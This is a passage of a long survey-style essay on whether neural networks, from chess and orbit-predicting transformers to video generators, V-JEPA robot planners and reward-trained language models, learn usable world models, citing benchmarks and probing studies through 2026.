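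Changing the training objective helps only a little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained taxi models on shortest routes to predict up to eight turns ahead. Because this can encourage a network to represent impossible shortcuts, they also trained the predicted internal states to match those the network reached by following the real route. Compression rose from 11% to 14%, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%.

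The taxi models had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and trained only on routes, but Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on general language models. They gave the models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated the two sets as equivalent only 21% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how current models would do, but the result shows that the gap isn't limited to small networks.

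### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a simpler standard. A model is *sound* if the model's next move is legal after any legal sequence of moves. One counterexample shows that a model isn't sound, so they built opponents to search for one.

Researchers trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contained, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models trained on the largest sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. At 99.9% per move, a model would make 60 legal moves in a row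 about 94% of the time.

The opponent always played White and made only legal moves. The strongest opponent checked, for each legal move, how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, and played the move that made this probability highest. Each game began from one of 1,000 openings taken from the model's training data.

None of the chess models was sound. The strongest opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against models trained to predict the next token in random games. The model trained on Lichess games seemed much more robust, with illegal moves in about 39% of games. But its advantage shrank when Balogh and Jelasity began the games with random legal moves instead of familiar openings.

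| White's strategy against the Lichess model | Familiar opening | 20 random moves first | 40 random moves first | 60 random moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| The model's own favorite legal moves | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| Looking for an illegal reply | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

(The figures are the share of games in which the model made an illegal move.)

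Balogh and Jelasity think that good games teach a model to put most of its probability on a few strong moves, which keeps play in familiar positions. This would also help explain why random games looked worse here than in Othello. A model trained on random games might give each of perhaps 30 legal moves a probability of about 3%, so an illegal move needs only slightly more than that to become the model's top choice. This is much less likely to happen when a model puts 60% on one strong move.

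Another training method taught models the full set of legal moves in each position instead of the one move that someone played. Many of these models became extremely unreliable as soon as a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. The rules of chess don't change after move 150, so a model that worked from the board alone should not have failed there.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe to read the board from each model's last layer, then built an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. If the models picked their moves using that board, this should have been a powerful attack. Against the Lichess model it worked in only about 6% of games, less often than random moves did. When a model did make an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too (about 81% of the time for the Lichess model), so the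 model had the information needed to reject it.

Training a model to both predict moves and report the board made almost no difference to soundness. In the last layer, the changes that would improve the board reports were almost unrelated to those that would improve the move predictions.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a board representation that probes can read, but it doesn't overturn the Othello results. The probes read only the last layer, while the Othello researchers edited earlier layers. A board representation in the middle of a chess model might still influence the move and leave an unused copy in the last layer. Editing the middle layers of these chess models would be a better test.

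The failure rates don't carry over to large language models, which can write out the position and check a move before making it. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most models in 2024 could barely compete with an opponent that moved at random, often because they made illegal moves. The better reasoning models of 2025 followed the rules and played much better chess. *LLM Chess* (2025), the benchmark's paper, also reports a clear gap between reasoning models and others. But the models can retrieve the board at any time, so they don't have to keep track of it.

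Language models have done less well in other tests. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played more than 800 games. None could beat an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), models must find the single best move in a given position. At the benchmark's release in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%, while five fairly strong human players solved between 40% and 75% of a somewhat harder sample. Because the model receives the full position, a low score suggests trouble with looking ahead more than with remembering the board.

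### Maps, dates and rhymes

Nobody can list every valid way to continue a passage of ordinary English, so studies of large models mostly look for particular facts in their internal activity. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places. Weighted sums of the largest model's activity, known as probes, captured about 90% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. The probes did clearly worse on countries left out of their training, though still better than chance. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

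A map like this is weaker evidence than the Othello board, since word counts alone contain a rough map. It also never changes, so it doesn't show whether a model can keep track of a situation as it changes.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024, produced some of its answers. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that stand for recognizable concepts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using an intermediate fact about the world, that Dallas is in Texas, and had not simply linked "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

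In their best-known experiment, they gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that picked each word only for its fit with the previous ones would not choose a rhyming word until it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although that didn't rhyme. They added a new word in 25 poems, and the line ended with it in about 70% of them.

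This is direct evidence that a model trained to predict one word at a time can choose a word several steps ahead and write a sentence that leads to it. The behavior meets part of the definition of planning, because the model forms more than one candidate ending and one of them shapes what it writes. It's less clear whether the model evaluates the consequences of each ending, and those consequences are all in its own text. The model had also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produced the ability.

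A later Anthropic study is more informative about keeping track of something that changes. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues examined how the same model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model kept a running estimate of the number of characters in the current line and compared it with the width of earlier lines to judge whether the next word would fit. When the researchers changed the estimate, the model broke the line in a different place. In this task, a general language model updates a state and uses it, though the state is a single number and far simpler than a chess position.

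Large models can also encode a situation correctly and then describe it wrongly. Marcus cites a study by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who found this by using probes to read a model's internal encoding of simple facts about people in a passage, such as who lives where. Marcus expects that the encoding would become unreliable too if there were more facts and they were more complicated.

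### Language models as simulators

A more direct way to look for a transition model is to ask the language model for the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate text-based environments. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model must predict what the agent would then see. The conversation so far serves as the state, so the language model is acting as a transition model in the strict sense.

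Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote exactly the right response 65% of the time in a simulated household and 57% of the time in a simulated science lab. With three examples, it reached 77% in the household and 73% in the lab. The model had never trained specifically on this task, and the scoring was strict, since a correct description in different words counted as a mistake.

Small open models did much better after training on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. One with 7 billion parameters was right more than 98% of the time in the household and the lab. In both, it started with a full description of the environment, including things the agent couldn't see, so it only had to update it. On a shopping website, where it couldn't know what a search would return, it was right 79% of the time.

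Errors can build up over a task even when a model predicts single steps with high accuracy, so Li, Wang and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks in the simulated environments and then repeated the same actions in the real ones. In the household, the repeated actions succeeded on average 96% as often as actions the agents chose while working in the real environment. On the shopping site, the figure was 67%. For one agent there, the figure rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the simulation began with real search results.

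The simulators' reliability also depended on which agent was acting. They were trained on episodes from GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent, and were often less reliable for weaker agents that did odd things. In the lab, training on episodes from several agents instead of one raised the figure for one weak agent from 49% to 81%. MuZero's learned model had the same weakness.

An agent can use such a simulator to plan. Buying the wrong item on the shopping site ends the task, so agents simulated each purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%. With up to 50 checks, it was only 26%, perhaps because the repeated checks led the agent into unfamiliar behavior.

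These results show that language models can learn accurate transition models when trained to predict what follows an action, but not that a language model uses one to simulate outcomes when it chooses its own actions. In the shopping experiment, the researchers added the simulation step themselves.

### Grids learned from a prompt

A flexible agent would also need to model a world it first meets after training. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) by placing unrelated words on a hidden grid, so that their ordinary meanings gave no clue to the layout. A language model read the words along a long random walk over the grid, so if "city" and "wing" were neighbors, one sometimes came right after the other.

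In four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the internal representations of the words gradually took on the layout of the grid. The models could also continue the walk correctly, but they often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, only a few formatting tokens later. Even then, the grid was at least as clear in their internal activity as before.

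In a harder task, the prompt contained the walk followed by several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly, scoring at most about 40% on a grid of 16 words. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself. The words' representations reflected the grid less clearly when the words appeared again in the examples. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these representations are largely *inert*, meaning a probe can find them but the model can't readily use them for something else.

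The planner in the maze could use one map to find food and then water, but these models failed to reuse a map in this way. They failed in much the same way as the small chess models, but they were trained on ordinary text.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the harder task to leading reasoning models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better, especially when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their trouble was working out the grid from the walk or using it afterward. Newer models may well do better. Writing out their reasoning gives models another place to keep a map, but in these tests it helped only some of the time. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently got worse, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved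 substantially.

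## What image, video and motion models have learned about the physical world

One might expect image and video models to model the physical world more directly than language models do, because they learn from pictures of it rather than from what people have written about it.

Suppose a ball rolls off a table and drops behind a sofa. A physical world model would have to capture how gravity speeds up the fall and keep track of the ball while the sofa hides it. Tracking the hidden ball requires some representation of depth, since the sofa is nearer to the camera than the ball. To be useful to an agent, the model would also have to predict what would happen if someone moved the sofa.

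A video generator could produce a convincing clip of this scene without doing any of that. Many different clips would look right, and few viewers would notice if the ball rolled out half a second late. A generator trained on thousands of similar clips might reproduce how they usually continue. Researchers therefore need stricter tests than whether the output looks real.

### Texture and depth in still images

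Image classifiers can recognize objects mainly by texture rather than shape. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 96% of the time. A standard network called ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time. It still classified ordinary photographs well because shape and texture nearly always agree in them.

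ResNet-50 relied on texture much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right because the coin was always there, and a similar remedy worked. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles so that texture no longer predicted the label, and the network then went by shape 81% of the time. Later models favored shape with less intervention. A very large classifier from 2023 went by shape 87% of the time, and the image generator Imagen did so 99% of the time when researchers used it as a classifier. Texture bias is therefore not inherent to neural networks, though recognizing shapes is still far from representing a scene in three dimensions.

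In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg looked for such a representation in Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It was trained on captioned images without depth information. Yet a linear probe could read from the model's activity roughly how far each part of the scene was from the camera and which parts belonged to the main object. The probe could do this in the first few steps, when the unfinished picture would look mostly like noise to a person.

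The researchers also changed the generator's internal activity so that the probe placed the main object somewhere else, and the object moved in the finished picture. The generator was therefore using its representation of the scene's layout. This is good evidence of a state representation, although generating a still picture doesn't require predicting how the scene would change.

### Planets without gravity

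In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's explanation.

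Researchers simulated planets in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Their test for a world model, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. Suppose a network has learned to predict movements along a line of five positions, where every sequence starts at the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at the second position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network a little further on some sequences, each labeled by its final position. They check which labels it gives to other sequences, and repeat the procedure with new random labels. A network that generalizes by position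 should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place.

Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) for the label that the adapted network gives it. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network treats sequences that lead to the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. Both are necessary because a network that labels everything 0 would score perfectly on R-IB without distinguishing any states.

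On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on the five-position line scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, although all its predicted moves were legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same legal moves. They seemed to have learned only what they needed to know about the board to predict the next move.

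Orbits don't have a short list of possible states, so Vafa and colleagues used a continuous version of the test for them. It compared the network with an ideal learner given each planet's mass, position and velocity. The network often generalized differently for very similar states and in the same way for very different ones.

They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

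F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the ideal learner's predictions.

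The five formulas shouldn't be taken too literally, because if a network's answers are mostly error, a search will fit the error and find a different formula each time. The force test was also partly unfair, because the ideal learner had the planets' masses from the start. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so a list of positions contains very little information about mass.

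### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the failure and found that three training choices mattered.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide, and made every bin a separate token. The network starts training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so it has to learn the map of space from the data. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, the best linear estimate of each token's location captured only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit drawn on this map appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

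In a simpler task, predicting a wave in one dimension, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where R² is the share of the variation captured, V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins would therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Giving the network continuous coordinates removes the need to learn a map, but makes its errors build up faster. Its predicted planets soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried.

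The network still didn't represent forces well until they shortened its memory. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time step and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last pulls it toward the sun. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at a distance of 1 has an acceleration of 1, so with a time step of 0.2 the pull shifts its next position by 0.04. At a distance of 2, the shift is only 0.01. A network that receives two positions has to compute this correction, while one that receives a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

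Linear probes found what this would lead one to expect:

| Positions in memory | Force captured by the probe (R²) | Shape of the ellipse captured by the probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's failure in the first study depended on how the researchers presented the data and how much of the past the network could use. The study therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose network can't learn to represent forces from prediction alone.

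But the reply strengthens the narrower conclusion that good prediction doesn't show that a network has found the underlying law. The networks with long memories predicted orbits more accurately than those with short ones but represented the forces less well, so training for accuracy alone would favor a Keplerian model over one based on forces.

The success is also limited. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. Every planet in their data orbited an identical sun, so the network could learn how gravity weakens with distance but not how it depends on the sun's mass. They used probes to look for forces but did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is still unknown whether the short-memory network would use those forces to learn a new task.

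### Simulated balls and real dominoes

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video generators on simple simulated scenes in which balls moved at a steady speed, collided or flew in an arc. They trained the generators on up to 3 million clips, then had them continue clips from the first few frames. With enough data and a large enough model, the results were almost perfect when the balls' speeds and sizes were within the training range. Outside that range the errors were about ten times as large, and more data or a larger model didn't solve the problem.

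The generators did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers increased the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of clips with visible physical errors fell from 67% to 10%. But the generators often seemed to copy the most similar training example, with similarity depending mainly on color. One trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

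These were small generators trained on artificial scenes. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests commercial ones on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 real experiments recorded on video. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes before it should fall. In another, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. Each generator received either the last frame before the main event or up to three seconds of video, usually with a description of the scene, and had to produce the next five seconds.

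The score measures how closely the generated clip matches the real one, mainly in where, when and how much movement occurs. Even two real takes of the same experiment differ, so Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice and set the agreement between the two takes at 100. The best of eight generators scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its clips were the most realistic. When a language model compared Sora's clips with real ones, it identified the fake 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

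Some failures were clearly physical. In one clip, a burning match touched water, a candle appeared from nowhere, and the match lit it. But Sora also tended to cut to a new camera angle, which lowered its score for reasons other than physics. Realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated across the eight generators, but that is too small a sample to show that they are unrelated.

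A later audit suggests we should treat these scores with some caution. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the 198 test clips had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. The wording of the descriptions mattered a lot. Given the original description of a rubber duck sitting on a table, one generator added a hand that reached in and touched the duck. The hand disappeared when the description specified that nothing else happened.

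Sora 2, the next version of OpenAI's generator, scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025. Given the same descriptions in April 2026, it averaged 12.7. Better descriptions raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Rädsch and colleagues compared six generators on the corrected test, which also uses a new scoring formula, and found scores between 25 and 35.

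One of these six generators, a small version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 family of world models, scored 29.1. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that a larger version, which Nvidia trained further to turn pictures into video, ranked first on a public leaderboard among models that anyone can download.

Another kind of test scores each clip using questions about it, such as whether the right objects appear and whether they interact plausibly. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Another AI model answered the questions, so the scores also depend on how accurately it interprets video, but they fit the other evidence that generators are better at depicting what a scene contains than what happens in it.

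### Solving problems by making a video

If a video generator has a general model of the world, it should be useful for tasks that nobody trained it to do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for each of 62 tasks and generated 12 videos per task. The tasks ranged from finding the edges of objects to solving mazes. In small mazes, where the video had to show a marker moving along the path to the exit, Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

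A language model rewrites the user's instructions before they reach Veo 3's video generator, so that model might have solved some of the tasks itself. To check, the researchers gave key tasks to a language model alone, and it couldn't reliably solve them from the picture. Much of the ability therefore seems to come from the video generator.

Success within ten attempts is a generous standard, however, because an agent that acts on a prediction needs to know which attempt is right. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and concluded that the model was not yet reliable enough to use by itself. Veo 3 could often locate an object and keep its details consistent, but it struggled when the object was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

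### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, argued in 2022 that a world model should predict an abstract representation of what comes next, which can leave out unpredictable details, rather than generate every pixel. In a video of a tree in the wind, for example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and an agent can walk past the tree without knowing. A network that has to predict pixels must still use much of its capacity on the leaves.

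He called this design a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. In the video versions, the researchers hide part of a clip and train the network to reduce

‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

where x is the visible part and y is the hidden part. E is an encoder that turns video into a representation, P predicts the representation of the hidden part, and Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

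If the encoder gave every clip the same representation, the prediction would always be perfect, but the network would have learned nothing. The slow copy helps prevent this because training can't directly adjust the target to make it easier to predict.

The argument has two weak points. Modern video generators can show one possible movement of the leaves in detail instead of a blurry average of them all. And an encoder that can discard details may discard important ones, such as a small ball. Dreamer's performance depended heavily on reconstructing images, which suggests that pixels can be a useful training signal even if predicting them is wasteful. The question is therefore which method works better with the same amount of data and computing power.

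One test treats a model's prediction error as a measure of surprise. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed V-JEPA, a video model of this kind, pairs of clips. One clip in each pair was possible and the other broke a physical rule, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. On one set of simulated clips, V-JEPA made larger prediction errors on the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, while models that predicted pixels were close to the 50% expected by chance. Later that year, other researchers at Meta built a harder set with more complex scenes. The models they tested on it did little better than chance, while people were nearly perfect.

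### From watching videos to moving a robot arm

Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 and used it to control a robot. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. This predictor is a transition model in the strict sense, though it predicts representations instead of images.

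To give the robot a goal, the researchers showed it a picture of the desired result. The system considered many possible sequences of movements and looked for one that minimized

‖P(E(now), actions) − E(goal)‖

The arm carried out the first movement, looked again and made a new plan. In two laboratories that had provided none of the training data, it moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes using an earlier Cosmos model that generated video.

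This is some of the clearest evidence that a model trained mostly by watching can support planning in the physical world. But the tasks were simple, and the system needed pictures of the intermediate goals to move an object. It was also sensitive to the camera's position.

Its successors address some of these problems. V-JEPA 2.1, from March 2026, represents small parts of the image more precisely and raised the success rate for grasping objects with a real robot by 20 percentage points. LeWorldModel, released the same month by a group that includes LeCun, doesn't need the slow copy of the encoder. It keeps the representations from becoming identical by pushing them to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. It has about 15 million parameters and can train on a single chip in a few hours, though the researchers tested it mainly on simulated control tasks.

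Jianhao Yuan and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 to improve a video generator. Their system favored clips with lower surprise scores from V-JEPA 2, and it won a 2025 Physics-IQ competition with a score of 62.6. The generator could evidently produce more accurate clips than it usually did, and V-JEPA 2, the less visual of the two models, helped to find them.

### Is watching enough?

In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can't develop real physical intuition by watching alone, because it learns what tends to follow what without acting on anything and observing the result. They trained a video generator with 14 billion parameters on 2 million recordings of robots at work, and it scored 80% for physical accuracy on their own benchmark, ahead of the other generators they tested.

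This doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. The benchmark and WoW's training data both show robots handling objects, so WoW had an advantage that has nothing to do with cause and effect. Chi and colleagues also found that WoW still produced physically impossible events. People or other programs controlled the robots in its training recordings, so WoW didn't select the actions.

V-JEPA 2 suggests a compromise in which a model learns mostly from video and needs only a small amount of data about actions. Cosmos 3 takes a similar approach but, unlike V-JEPA 2, generates video. Nvidia further trained one version on about 350 hours of robot recordings to predict an arm's next 32 movements, which take about two seconds, and the resulting video. *Cosmos 3* reports that this version ranked first on three tests of robot control when Nvidia submitted it. So a model trained to generate pixels can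 still control a robot well.

Unlike V-JEPA 2, which plans by comparing the results of different options, this robot produces its movements directly. To save time, it also skips the step that would turn its prediction into a visible video. Its success shows that learning to predict video can help train a good policy.

### Seeing and reasoning

Language models that accept images face a more basic problem, because they can't reason well about a scene they have misread. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

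The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols.

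Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring of 2026, so these results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The share of errors that are visual also depends on how many of the questions involve images. The limited benefit of extra reasoning is more informative, because it suggests that the difficulty is in extracting information from the image.

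Harder visual tests show a much larger gap between models and people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses 85 puzzles that require searching the whole picture carefully, such as counting separate regions or following a path. In July, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of them, while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and programming. Newer models may do better, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) still finds consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily.

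*HumanSightBench* also points out that models can answer some questions in older visual tests from general knowledge or clues in the wording. A model asked about the color of a banana can answer "yellow" without using the image, much as ResNet-50 could recognize an elephant from a patch of skin. An agent that has to keep track of its surroundings needs to notice when the banana is green.

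## What reward training builds in game-playing agents and language models

The text, image and video models described so far learned mostly through prediction. In 2021 four reinforcement learning researchers, including Sutton and AlphaZero's lead developer David Silver, proposed that reward could in principle explain nearly every ability we associate with intelligence.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that reward can express a very wide range of goals, since one number can combine several aims, allow for risk, or record a user's thumbs-up. It then argues that in a complicated environment, earning the most reward possible would require many abilities. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels. The paper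 also argues that the particular reward hardly matters. An agent that got +1 for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help it, and set up a pebble-collecting company.

The argument so far does not depend on learning, and it would also hold for a squirrel born knowing everything. The last step is a conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error to maximize reward in a rich enough environment will in practice become generally intelligent. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from wins and losses. But AlphaZero also had the rules of the game, which gave it a perfect model of how each move changes the board, and a squirrel has no such model of its environment.

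Peter Vamplew and colleagues object in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with conflicting aims needs a separate reward for each. Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. That complaint is fair about the claim that the best behavior must include every ability the environment demands, because the claim is close to true by definition. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, finds that the hypothesis overlaps substantially with radical behaviorism. Silver and colleagues had already noted in their paper that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviorism, lets an agent build and use an internal state.

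Byrnes, in an essay also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, makes the more specific objection that perception and belief need a training signal that depends on accuracy instead of on how pleasant the truth is. Suppose Ned goes camping in the outback, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a spider. The experience should make him less keen on camping. But if the same negative reward trained his whole brain, it would also make him less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and less likely to recognize a spider.

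Silver and colleagues could accept this, because their hypothesis is about what an agent's abilities are for. "Reward is enough" explicitly allows for an agent that learns to predict its observations and plans with the predictions, as long as it does so to get more reward. On that reading, the hypothesis doesn't favor conditioning over world models, since a rat that uses a mental map is also maximizing reward.

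### How much can one number teach?

The conjecture about learning faces a simpler difficulty, which is that a reward carries very little information. If a learner succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. A learner that almost always fails finds out almost nothing from failing again.

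Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reward directly after pretraining. The model made 5.3 million attempts at problems, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits of information from reward, less than a typical phone photo contains. Longer tasks yield even less information for the same computation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that tasks at the limit of a model's ability can take more than a million tokens per attempt, and that reward training then yields roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. *bits per sample* adds that each attempt takes a lot of computation and also yields little information, and that these two problems multiply.

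Yet reward training works on language models, sometimes with large gains after only ten updates. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that the few bits of information a reward provides are the useful ones. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, but most of that feedback has no bearing on whether the model solves a problem. The essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts generally works less well than rewarding them, even though imitation also gives feedback on every token.

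A few bits can make only a small change, so on this account reward can train a model to solve a task if the pretrained model is already close to solving it, but could not teach a model English from nothing. The essay also uses this to explain why reward training helps much more on some tasks than others.

The change made by reward training can be very small. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, whose abstract appears in Lukas' Notes, reports that a language model with 8 billion parameters reached 91% on a test of grade-school math after reward training that adjusted only 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes. Arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so nearly all the competence must have been in the model beforehand, at least for problems this easy.

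The shortage of information is therefore a serious objection to learning everything from reward, but a weak one to using reward late in training. Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that an agent can get more from each reward by learning values, which spread the reward back to earlier states, and that it can also learn from its observations. But an agent that learned from its observations would get much of its knowledge from prediction rather than from reward.

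### Sutton in 2026

Sutton is now building a company, Oak Lab, around learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he puts at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He complains that the field treats it as all of intelligence.

Sutton's main objection is that a language model's parameters stop changing when people start using it. He and his cofounder Khurram Javed believe that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. If so, any agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They also reject training on artificial data, because a program that generates data is a small world by comparison, and people have to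 notice and fix its mistakes.

Sutton wants agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. Javed says they should learn from simulators they make themselves, since an agent can correct its own simulator when it is wrong. Sutton says the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allows that there may be a counterexample. MuZero and V-JEPA 2 both look like counterexamples. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is more defensible. People use this kind of abstraction when they think of flying to another city as a single step.

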